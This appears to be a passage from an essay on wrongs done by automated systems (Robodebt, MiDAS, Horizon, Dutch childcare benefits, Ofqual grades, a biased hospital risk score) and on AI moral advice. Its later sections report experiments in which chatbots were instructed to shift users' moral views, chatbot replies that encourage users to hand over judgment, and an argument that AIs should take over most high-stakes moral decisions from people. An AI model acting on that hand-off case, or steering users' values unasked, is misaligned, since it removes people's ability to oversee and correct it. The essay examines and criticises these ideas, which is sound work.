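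These conditions are easier to identify afterwards than at the time, and they rest on a handful of cases chosen partly because their outcomes are known. They can also delay action when an alarm is justified, as the Lords' unfinished hearings on the slave trade did. A hearing also helps most when the person already has some standing. Gary Ramona, a winery executive in California, lost his job and his marriage after his daughter recovered memories of abuse in therapy. He sued her therapists, and in 1994 a jury awarded him $500,000. Carrie Buck's younger sister Doris, whom the same Virginia institution sterilized in 1928, thought she had had an appendix operation until around 1980, when she found out why she had never been able to have children.

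## How wrongs done by automated systems came to light

The justices who decided Carrie Buck's case relied on what officials had written about her and never heard her own account. Since the late 1990s, institutions have trusted computer output in much the same way. Four of the six cases below involve false accusations of debt, fraud or theft. In the fifth, a regulator used a formula to grade teenagers who had not sat exams, and in the sixth, hospitals used risk scores to choose patients for extra care.

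### Debts made by averaging

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began a scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010. A person's benefit depended on what she earned each fortnight, but the tax office had only an annual figure. The department divided that figure by 26 and treated the result as her fortnightly income.

Suppose a woman was out of work and on benefits for half the year, truthfully reported no income for that time, and earned A$26,000 in the other half. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged her earnings over the whole year to A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. The department left people to disprove such debts, often with payslips from years before. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) found that averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with the law. According to Mortgage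 Business, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. It collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reports, and the commission linked the scheme to at least three suicides.

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a system it began using in October 2013 to detect fraud. The software compared people's claims with employers' records. According to claimants' lawsuits, it also spread a quarter's earnings evenly over its weeks. When the figures differed, the agency sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. It then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024) reports that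 the state later admitted no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions.

An early state review found that 93% of the fraud findings made without human review were wrong, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The state auditor found that fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), though people who appeal presumably have stronger cases than people who don't. The agency's full review covered 62,784 findings against 49,910 people, and Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of them.

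### Accusations of theft and fraud

From 1999 the British Post Office kept its branches' accounts on Horizon, a system from the technology company Fujitsu. The subpostmasters who ran local branches were self-employed, and the Post Office held them liable for missing money. Errors in Horizon made money appear to be missing when it was not. Jo Hamilton ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire. When Horizon showed a shortfall of about £2,000, she followed the helpline's instructions and the figure doubled. The Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, charged her with theft although its investigator had found no evidence of theft. She pleaded guilty to false accounting so that the Post Office would drop the theft charge.

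The public inquiry into the Post Office scandal estimates that about 1,000 people were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system* reports that 236 people went to prison. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, sees a "real possibility" that Horizon contributed to 13 suicides.

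The Dutch tax authority also pays childcare benefits. NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) reports that from 2012 officials treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of the cost themselves. From 2013 officials also used a statistical model, trained on earlier applications, to score new ones for risk. Lacking Dutch citizenship raised a parent's score, and officials examined the applications with the highest scores. They then applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which a parent who had underpaid her share by a few hundred euros could have to repay the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The software helped choose whom to investigate, but officials and the rule caused most of the harm.

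The authority labelled at least 10,000 people fraudsters, according to DutchNews (2021), and has since recognized many more victims. Some lost jobs, marriages or homes. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) reports that child protection authorities took hundreds of children from affected families.

### Why nobody believed the accused

An accusation of fraud makes the accused's denial less believable, since a fraudster would deny it too. The effect resembles testimonial injustice, but it can happen without any earlier prejudice against the speaker. Many subpostmasters were among the most trusted people in their villages until Horizon showed a shortfall. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence otherwise, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence. Subpostmasters who rang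 the helpline recalled staff telling them that nobody else had the problem.

Welfare claimants and Dutch parents with two nationalities started with less credibility. In February 2017 an Australian writer, Andie Fox, complained in a newspaper about how the welfare agency had pursued her for a debt. The government gave details from her file to a journalist, who published an article taking the agency's side. Other claimants could see that the same might happen to them if they complained in public.

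Dozens of similar complaints from strangers were much harder to explain away as lies or mistakes than a single complaint, so exposure usually began when somebody collected them. Alan Bates lost his branch in Wales in 2003 after refusing to accept Horizon's figures. In 2009 a trade magazine published his account with those of six other subpostmasters, and more people came forward. In Australia, volunteers set up a website called Not My Debt around the start of 2017 to gather claimants' stories. A few months earlier, the department had gone from sending about 20,000 letters a year to about 20,000 a week.

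In Eindhoven, the lawyer Eva González Pérez noticed that many parents who used the same childminding agency had lost their benefits at the same time. The Dutch national ombudsman investigated and published a report on 232 of these families in August 2017. Steve Gray, an advocate for unemployed people, helped expose Michigan's false accusations. The governor later put him in charge of the agency he had criticized, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021).

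Some people inside these institutions knew about the problems years before the public did, but admitting them would have been expensive and embarrassing. Government lawyers in Australia advised in 2014, before Robodebt began, that averaging would be unlawful. A lawyer at the Dutch tax authority wrote in a March 2017 memo that the authority had wronged the Eindhoven parents and should compensate them, but her superiors set the memo aside. Senior people at the Post Office knew that the original version of Horizon could make errors.

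### What forced a change

Public criticism of Robodebt was heavy by the end of 2016, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes, but the government kept averaging incomes for almost three more years. Claimants who appealed to a tribunal could win. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* mentions numerous first-level decisions that rejected averaging, but the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The department could have appealed to the next level, which did publish them, but it accepted its losses and kept using the method against other claimants.

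Legal aid lawyers then took the matter to the Federal Court, where the government could not keep the result private. The government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone in November 2019, about a week before the court declared a debt of this kind unlawful. In 2020 it settled a class action by refunding more than A$720 million, dropping demands for another A$400 million and paying A$112 million in compensation. The claimants reopened the case after the royal commission found new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million if the courts approved. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* gives the total cost as A$2.4 billion.

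The subpostmasters also had to go to court. A group of 555 sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 the judge compared its insistence that Horizon was reliable to maintaining that the earth is flat. The Post Office settled for £58 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal costs. By then it had stopped prosecuting people on Horizon evidence, but most of the convictions still stood. In January 2024 more than ten million people watched *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, an ITV drama about the case. Within about a week the prime minister promised a law to quash the convictions, and Parliament passed it that May.

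The facts in the drama had been public for years. Like the *Brookes* diagram, it succeeded by making existing evidence vivid. But a judge had settled what was wrong with Horizon before the drama aired, so ministers could not use a factual dispute as an excuse.

By early 2026 the government had quashed 611 convictions under the new law. Another 174 people had not answered letters asking about their convictions, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from 're-traumatising' redress system* (2026). A lawyer for claimants thought some were too frightened or mistrustful to reply. *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) puts total payments at about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants by 30 September 2026. Late that year, police were concentrating on 15 suspects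 (Rowe, *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*), and the inquiry had not yet published its final report.

The courts gave Dutch parents little help at first. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years and changed its reading only in October 2019. By then journalists and two persistent members of parliament had made the affair national news. DutchNews' *'Unparalleled wrong' was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports that a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges. The government resigned the next month, in January 2021, and pledged at least €30,000 to each affected family. Many were still waiting for effective compensation in February 2024, when a second inquiry reported. In DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024), the couple who had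 been that inquiry's first witnesses said they were still fighting to get their children home from foster care.

In Michigan, a union and a legal advocacy centre sued in 2015, and the agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings that August. A separate class action took until January 2024 to reach a final $20 million settlement. Only people whose money the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015 could share in it. They were about 8,100 of the roughly 40,000 people accused, according to the AI Incident Database.

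### Four days in August

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, reversed course much faster. In March 2020 the government cancelled A-levels, the exams that largely decide university places, because of Covid. Teachers instead estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual thought the estimates were too generous overall, so it used a formula to set grades. The formula took the grades of earlier pupils at the same school, adjusted them for how the 2020 pupils had done in previous exams, and assigned them in the order of the teachers' ranking. A strong pupil at a school with a weak record could therefore get a lower grade because of earlier pupils' results. In very small classes Ofqual mostly used the teachers' estimates, which helped private schools, where such classes are more common.

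The education committee of the House of Commons warned in July that Ofqual's grading model might be unfair to some schools. Its chair, Robert Halfon, later said the committee had asked Ofqual to publish the model immediately, but Ofqual waited until results day, 13 August. According to HEPI's *The exams catastrophe* (2020), *The Guardian* reported a week before results day that nearly 40% of teachers' grades would be lowered. Neither warning changed the plan. After the results came out, pupils protested outside the education ministry and parents called their MPs. On 17 August the government dropped the calculated grades and gave pupils the grades their teachers had estimated.

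### A bias that no patient could see

American hospitals run programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nurses and appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, many hospitals use commercial software to score patients by risk. Such tools cover about 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used tool at a large academic hospital, using data from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients.

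The tool did not use race, but at the score above which the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function at the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by repeatedly replacing a healthier white patient just above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the two were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

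The software's makers had trained it to predict how much a patient's care would cost in the following year, as a stand-in for how ill the patient would be. Sicker people usually cost more to treat, but in the hospital data, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Some Black patients found it harder to get to a doctor, and others had less reason to trust one or got less treatment when they went. An accurate forecast of spending therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

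Whether the tool looked biased depended on what researchers compared it with. Let *R* be the risk score and *Y* the outcome that matters. A score is well calibrated across race if patients with the same *R* have the same average *Y* whether they are Black or white:

*E*[*Y* | *R*, Black] = *E*[*Y* | *R*, white]

Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs, but the number of illnesses they had differed widely. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. An actuaries' society had already evaluated the ten most widely used tools, including this one, but it measured only how accurately they predicted costs. Its test therefore could not detect the problem, just as discharge figures could not show what lobotomy did to a patient's personality.

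Doctors did not correct the error either, although they made the final decisions. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if staff had picked at random among people with the same scores, a difference small enough to be chance. Training a new model on illness instead of cost had a much larger effect. Its highest-risk group was 26.7% Black, compared with 14.1% for a similar model trained on cost.

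The study comes from one hospital and counts only illnesses that doctors had recorded, so it may understate illness in people who rarely saw a doctor. But the manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

No patient had complained about the score, because patients who missed out got no refusal letter and usually did not know the score existed. Even those who knew about it could not have told whether it was unfair without seeing other patients' records. Companies rarely let outsiders study such tools in this detail, but Obermeyer and colleagues could because they had the scores, the data used to calculate them and records of what later happened to each patient.

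### How long exposure took

The times in the table start from the first year of use or, for the hospital tool, the first year of data. The last column gives the time until the institution stopped or changed the practice. In several cases, compensation came long after that.

| Case | What first exposed it | Delay | What forced a change | Time until it stopped or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-level grades, 2020 | Pupils' protest | Same day | Public pressure on ministers | 4 days |
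| MiDAS, from 2013 | Claimants' advocates, then lawsuits | About 1½ years | Lawsuits and pressure from advocates | About 2 years |
| Robodebt, from 2015 | Claimants' stories in the press and online | About 1½ years | Federal Court case | About 4½ years |
| Dutch childcare benefits, from 2012 | Parents' lawyer, ombudsman's report | About 5 years | Press, parliament, a change of mind by the court | About 7 years |
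| Hospital risk scores, 2013 data | Researchers' audit of outcome data | At least 6 years | The manufacturer's own check of the audit | At least 6 years |
| Horizon, from 1999 | Subpostmasters' accounts in a magazine | About 10 years | Campaign and lawsuit, then a television drama | About 16 years for prosecutions, 25 for most convictions |

We might expect a wrong to be exposed quickly when it affects many people at once, some of them influential, and slowly when it affects scattered people whom nobody believes. The fastest and slowest cases in the table fit this well. Hundreds of thousands of pupils got their grades on the same morning, and many could compare them with what their teachers had expected. The Post Office used Horizon's figures to accuse subpostmasters one branch at a time over sixteen years, and each could believe he was the only one.

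The other cases fit less well. The press criticised Robodebt within months of the large increase in letters, which suggests that harming many people at once does attract publicity. But the scheme lasted almost three more years because the people it harmed had little power over the ministers running it. Michigan's victims were scattered, unemployed and officially labelled fraudsters, but their case still moved faster than Robodebt because a large union and experienced lawyers supported them. The hospital tool disadvantaged many patients at once, but none of them could see that it was doing so.

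Influence is also a weak explanation for the A-level result. Some parents were influential, but the formula benefited the most privileged pupils. The share of top grades rose more than twice as much at private schools as at comprehensive schools.

How hard it was to back down may explain the differences just as well. In England, ministers could switch to the teachers' grades, which were ready to use, and they had little time to wait because universities were about to fill their places. The Australian government had counted on savings from Robodebt in its budget. Michigan's agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan (2024), and the Post Office faced claims from everyone it had made to pay. Only one of the six wrongs was reversed quickly, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of influence from that of the difficulty of backing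 down. Scotland had reversed similar grades a week after issuing them, just before England's results came out, but it is not a separate test because the English protesters had seen the Scottish ones win.

### Errors with and without an outside standard

In most of these cases, critics could show that the institution was wrong without changing anyone's values. Australian law tied benefits to actual fortnightly income, which payslips recorded. Whether money had gone missing from Jo Hamilton's branch was a question of fact. Fraud in Michigan required intent, which a mismatch between two databases cannot establish. The hospitals said they wanted to find the sickest patients, so the researchers could judge the tool by that aim.

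Most of the programs were also simple. Anyone who understood Robodebt could redo its calculation by hand. Horizon was complicated but did ordinary bookkeeping, and only the Dutch model and the hospital tool had learned their scoring from past data. Even with these advantages, Horizon's critics needed twenty years to get a judgment.

Critics of a purely moral error may have no such standard to appeal to. Even if everyone had agreed on what lobotomy did to patients, they could still have disagreed about whether a calmer ward justified it. Two of the six cases come close to this, and they turned out very differently.

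Dutch parents could prove that they had made only small mistakes, but for years this did not help them, because the highest court accepted that the law required them to repay everything. They had to persuade people that the punishment was disproportionate. That is a moral judgment, but it also had a basis in Dutch law's general principle of proportionality, which the court relied on when it changed its position.

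There was even less evidence to settle the A-level dispute, because nobody can know what grade a pupil would have earned in an exam that never took place. Critics thought it wrong to lower a pupil's grade because of her school's past results. Ofqual replied that teachers' estimates were inconsistent, and its officials told MPs that September, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that the formula had made the results fairer than they would have been without it. Their argument had some merit. Once the teachers' grades stood, about 38% of entries got one of the top two grades, up from about 25% the year before. This was hard on pupils whose teachers had been strict, and on pupils in later years who had to compete with that year's pupils for places.

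The critics probably had the better argument, but they won in four days because ministers could not withstand the pressure. The same pressure might have overturned a fair formula that produced unpopular results. Camden reported in *'Fundamental mistake' to believe algorithm grades would 'ever be acceptable to public'* that Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs the "fundamental mistake" had been to believe the public would ever accept calculated grades. His admission concerned what people would tolerate and left open whether the grades were unjust. Ofqual (2025) told the public inquiry into the pandemic that maintaining standards sometimes leads to results the public finds "unpalatable", and that its role is then to explain them.

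## Moral advice from AI: how people respond, and the case for deferring

Unlike the pupils who protested against Ofqual's grades, who had never asked to be graded by a formula, someone who asks a chatbot whether to break a promise has chosen her adviser. She usually asks in private, where nobody else sees the answer. Its effect on her judgment depends a good deal on whether she thinks it over or simply accepts it.

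Moral deference means adopting a moral judgment because an adviser gives it, not because one sees the reasons for it. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) explains the difference with an example about the weather. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point at the window. If he tells her, her belief depends on his being reliable, and she should drop it if she finds out he was joking. If he points, she sees the rain herself, whether or not he is honest. Similarly, a philosophy teacher can tell students that it is wrong to treat people merely as a means, or take them through cases and arguments until they reach that conclusion themselves.

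Nearly everyone defers to physicists about physics, but deferring to others about morality seems odder. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) point out in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that it would be strange to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor says so. Critics say that moral deference stops people developing their own understanding, and that the resulting belief is not really theirs. These are real drawbacks, but they can be worth accepting. A planter's son in the 1820s who took a Quaker's word that slavery was wrong would have been right, even if he understood little about why, whereas thinking it over among other planters would probably have led him to the wrong answer.

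### How often people ask, and how alike the answers are

Few figures exist on moral advice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% of 121 participants reported asking a chatbot for advice on personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and 12% never did. The participants were heavy users (87% used chatbots at least a few times a week for any purpose), and many personal decisions have little to do with morality. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who think through ethical dilemmas with a chatbot, and others who object that a program assembling patterns from data cannot offer "grounded moral guidance".

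In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work. Among other things, they looked for users who handed moral judgments over to the AI. In some conversations, Claude called a person in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without asking what the user valued. Severe cases of any one kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though rates were much higher in conversations about relationships. Among conversations that users sent feedback on, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of user who sends feedback may have changed. Users also gave conversations with such cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its chatbot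 to win approval may unintentionally encourage deference.

If many people take moral advice from a few models, it matters how much the models differ. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares the verdicts of language models and human annotators on moral questions. The leading models agreed with one another 91.2% of the time, and the annotators 88.1%. After a correction for chance, the figures were 0.815 and 0.755, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This modest gap suggests that a second model's opinion is slightly less independent than a second person's. Models and people often reached the same verdict, but on different moral grounds.

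*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that different companies' models put different weights on values such as care, fairness, loyalty and respect for authority. Compared with a representative sample of American adults, though, most of the models give more weight to the values liberals stress and less to those conservatives stress, and more capable models lean further in this direction. Someone who asks three models the same question may therefore get much the same answer from each. These results are preliminary, because the sample of questions and answers was small. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a single model's moral judgments also shift with the language of the question, its framing, and the persona the user assigns, so two people who ask one model the same question in Swahili and in French may get different advice.

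### Three experiments on everyday dilemmas

Landes and colleagues ran three studies with adults in the United Kingdom to find out whether people who change their minds after AI advice are deferring or weighing the reasons. In the first study, 189 people read six everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would fetch $300 online. Each dilemma came with four sentences of advice recommending either the generous or the selfish option. OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants believed that the author was Frederick Shields, a man with a doctorate in philosophy. After reading the advice, participants marked what should be done on a 100-point scale.

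People who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than people who read generous advice. Whether the advice was attributed to a philosopher or an AI made no detectable difference to this effect, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable. But 189 people are too few to establish that the two labels work equally well. The results are consistent with the label changing the effect by up to about ten points in either direction, nearly as much as the effect itself.

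The second study, with 490 people, tested whether an adviser's record matters. Participants first asked a chatbot named AdviceAI their own questions. The researchers had instructed it to give half of them useful advice and the other half advice that only looked useful. When one person in the second group asked about teammates who did no work on a group project, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated the bad version about 70 points lower on a 100-point scale. AdviceAI then gave everyone normal advice on a dilemma they had already answered. Selfish advice moved answers about 18 points towards the selfish option in both groups, so the earlier bad advice made little difference. The 18-point shift is probably not typical, because the researchers had picked two dilemmas on which advice had worked well in the first study.

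Neither result shows that participants deferred to the adviser, because they might have been judging the arguments, and an unreliable adviser can still give a good one. In the third study, 663 people read advice that always recommended the selfish option, but the arguments for it varied. One group read the original reasons. Another read only the recommendation, with a neutral restatement of the dilemma as filler. The last group read that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price.

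The bare recommendation moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option. Good reasons raised the shift to roughly 10 points, judging by the published averages, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this backfire in their registered plans, so other researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on it.

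Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer when advice seems good enough, and stop when something in it is obviously wrong. They cite an independent experiment by Krügel and others, in which adding a justification did not make ChatGPT's advice on a life-and-death dilemma more persuasive. A less worrying explanation for part of the result is that the arguments for taking the money may have contained little that participants had not already thought of, since everyone can see that $300 is more than $200. Reasons might matter more when they contain something new. Even so, people who change their answer after a recommendation with no argument are probably deferring, and they seem to check only whether the advice is obviously wrong, which would not have led them to reject the published justifications for sterilization and lobotomy.

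### Changes that lasted two weeks

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues tested whether such shifts last. In Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, including a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed eight of the acts with chatbots. For four acts, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to change the person's rating by arguing for leniency if the first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. For the other four, a different chatbot kept the conversation away from morality.

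Forty-seven people returned two weeks later to rate the acts again. For acts that the chatbot had played down, their average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. Where the chatbot argued for a stricter judgment, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, but only 26 people had rated any act low enough for the chatbot to argue this. Ratings in the control conversations barely changed. Teng and colleagues write that the effect strengthened over the two weeks, but the changes between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant.

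The chatbot nearly always pushed towards the middle of the scale, but people who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the next time anyway, so the shift might have happened without the chatbot's influence. The control ratings would not reveal this because they average high and low answers together, and the drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule this explanation out. They also think participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them, because people found both chatbots equally likable and convincing. That evidence is indirect, since people can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still like it.

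Because this chatbot had instructions to persuade, the experiment suggests what a company or government could do with one. It does not measure what happens when someone asks an ordinary chatbot for advice. The title is also rather strong, given that people changed their ratings of particular acts they had just discussed, and the effect on how severely they wanted to punish those acts was weak and inconsistent.

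### The case for handing decisions over

People's readiness to defer could do good if the adviser is better than they are. The most ambitious recent argument of this kind is *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), which Matthew Adelstein wrote under the pen name Bentham's Bulldog while he was a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. He favours a hand-off, in which AI systems would have the authority to make most high-stakes moral decisions, not just advise on them.

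He expects AIs to be better than people in virtue, intellect and speed. Evolution shaped humans without regard to morality, and most people have each virtue only to a limited degree. Engineers can aim at virtue directly, so he sees no comparable limit on how compassionate or scrupulous an AI could become. A world with superintelligent machines would also pose very hard practical problems, such as how to divide resources in space or stop small groups from threatening whole civilizations. Some of these problems might require decisions faster than any human could make them.

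Bentham's Bulldog also draws on Evan Williams's argument that our own society is probably making serious moral errors. He suggests that we may be neglecting the suffering of wild animals, which most people have never thought about. We might also neglect future digital minds (conscious AI systems), which could vastly outnumber humans.

An alternative to deferring is to let AI advise while people keep the final say. His answer to this is the strongest part of the case for deferring. People often know what is right and don't do it, as when someone concludes that eating meat is wrong but keeps eating it. Societies also tend to correct the errors they least mind giving up, so the errors that remain are the ones they are most attached to and least likely to take advice on. He compares a human veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The history of slavery supports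 him, because American planters had decades of good advice and did not take it.

He does not want AIs to enforce today's values. He compares that to the ancient Egyptians imposing their values on every later society. His reflective AIs would keep examining moral arguments and change their values when the arguments warranted it. They would pursue objective moral truths if there are any, and otherwise a compromise between people's views. For example, after reflection, half of humanity might want to maximize total welfare, 30% might care only about people who will exist anyway, and 20% might count an extra life as good only above a certain quality. The AIs would then decide as a parliament with seats in those proportions would.

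He answers the complaint that handing decisions to AIs would deprive people of self-government by arguing that voters already leave most decisions to representatives. He adds that humans could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided about more distant resources. Above all, he thinks so much is at stake that it outweighs the loss of human control. He guesses that a world run on a fair compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible one, and that the default world would have less than a tenth of that. These guesses depend heavily on his views about how much good it does to create extra happy minds, and many philosophers reject those views.

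The argument applies only to AIs that meet six conditions.

| Condition | What people should establish before handing off |
|---|---|
| Alignment | The AI has no hidden aims. Evidence could come from good behaviour when it had a chance to misbehave, or from inspecting its inner workings |
| Philosophical aptitude | It wants to find moral truths, and is better at philosophy than the best humans |
| No lock-in | It will go on revising its values in response to new evidence |
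| Coherence | Its preferences are fairly stable and change only for good reasons |
| Intelligence | It is capable enough for the decisions it gets, and far superior to people before it gets most of them |
| Testing | It has done well with smaller decisions, such as running a company, and then with a period of joint high-stakes decisions |

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that current models are not coherent enough to defer to. If humans handed power to AI early, he would want a legal process for taking it back.

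Anyone who was sure that all six conditions held would need a special reason to prefer worse decisions made by people. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether anyone could be sure, and whether rival companies and governments would wait until they were sure. In the comments on Forethought's site, one reader argued that states and companies can rewrite an AI's values, so after a hand-off they could capture every institution at once. Bentham's Bulldog replied that an AI under a corporation's influence would presumably not be virtuous. The reader answered that a company could make its AI virtuous to encourage a hand-off, then seize control. A better answer to the reader's worry is the essay's proposal to require the leading models from several rival companies to agree on a plan before anyone acts on it. This protects against scheming by one company, but it is a weaker check on moral error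 if the models reason alike.

Another reader asked how an aligned AI could tell us that our values were wrong. Bentham's Bulldog's first condition mainly rules out hidden motives, and an honest adviser can disagree with the person it advises. An AI could not correct us if alignment required its aims to match ours.

### Philosophy that people would endorse

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith agrees that AIs will face moral questions that humans cannot answer for them, but does not want to put AIs in charge. Carlsmith works at Anthropic and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He describes philosophy as, among other things, a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, someone who meets a case that her settled views about honesty do not cover tests a principle against her intuitions and adjusts one or the other until they fit.

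His main example is manipulation. Brainwashing someone is clearly manipulative, but emotional rhetoric is harder to classify. An AI that could predict how a person would react to every possible wording would constantly have to judge which wordings were manipulative. It could not always ask for guidance, because the situation might be too complicated to explain or there might be no time. The way it worded the question might also determine the answer it got.

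There may be no objectively correct way to extend an ethical concept. Carlsmith doubts, for instance, that there is a single right way to work out from existing moral practice whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable. He therefore wants AIs to do the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. They would need the capability to reason that way and the disposition to do so. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the capability, since a superintelligence would know how people would think about manipulation. Getting them to use it is the harder problem.

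Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog disagree more about who should be in control along the way than about the goal. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that if there are moral truths, people would care about them after ideal reflection. Carlsmith denies that anyone needs to build an AI trustworthy enough to run the universe. He would rather have AIs that follow instructions, do not go rogue, and strengthen a civilization's processes for working out its own questions. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026), which its author calls highly speculative, similarly proposes that AIs should preserve the people and institutions that moral philosophy needs to keep developing, without settling on a final idea of the good.

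Carlsmith recognizes that different people may endorse different philosophies, but takes no position on whose endorsement his standard requires. Richard Furman, the South Carolina minister, extended the Golden Rule in a way that permitted slavery, while abolitionists concluded that it forbade slavery. Both sides might have kept their readings however long they reflected.

### Skills that people might lose

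People who let machines make moral judgments for them may become worse at making their own. Landes and colleagues discuss this worry, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. Moral judgment takes practice in noticing what matters in a situation, and people who rely on an adviser practise less. Someone who always follows satellite navigation gets worse at finding the way and may not mind, but Landes and colleagues think moral skill is valuable in itself, as part of being human. If an adviser gives orders without explanations, its users are also no better prepared to judge for themselves when it is unavailable.

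The evidence they cite for skill loss comes from navigation, so moral deskilling is still a prediction. Sharma and colleagues sensibly limit the concern to skills people need to see the world accurately, judge by their own values and act on them. Losing the ability to steer by the stars does no harm to a sailor with GPS, but moral judgment is plainly a skill people need for those purposes. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models a separate danger, in which selfish people exploit the users of an AI that always cooperates and cooperative people become rarer, but the result is purely theoretical.

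One reply is to design a Socratic adviser, as Landes and colleagues favour, which questions users and points out things they have missed but leaves the conclusion to them. They note that professional Go players improved after studying how AI programs play. The experiments with AdviceAI give some reason to doubt that this approach would work, since participants seem to have made little use of good arguments. But those arguments came with a recommendation, whereas a Socratic adviser would give users no verdict to defer to. Lack of demand may be a bigger obstacle, because users in Sharma and colleagues' data gave higher ratings to conversations in which they showed signs of handing over their judgment.

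Someone who cares mainly about good decisions could accept the loss of skill. Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that taking part in democracy is valuable only for its results, and the same could be true of exercising moral judgment. But accepting the loss conflicts with his own safeguard, a legal process for taking power back from AIs, which is useful only if enough people can still tell when the AIs have gone wrong.

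### Certifying skill without an answer key

Examiners can test a mathematician with problems whose answers they know, but nobody has the answers to the disputed questions of ethics. *doing good best*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that people who don't know the truth about an issue probably couldn't assess an AI's answer to it. One reader of the hand-off essay asked an AI system to criticize it and posted the result on Forethought's site, and this problem was the first criticism listed. Carlsmith explains that ethics is harder to check than most subjects because a forecast eventually turns out right or wrong, while moral views never get that kind of feedback. Seeing opinion converge on a moral view doesn't show people whether the view is correct.

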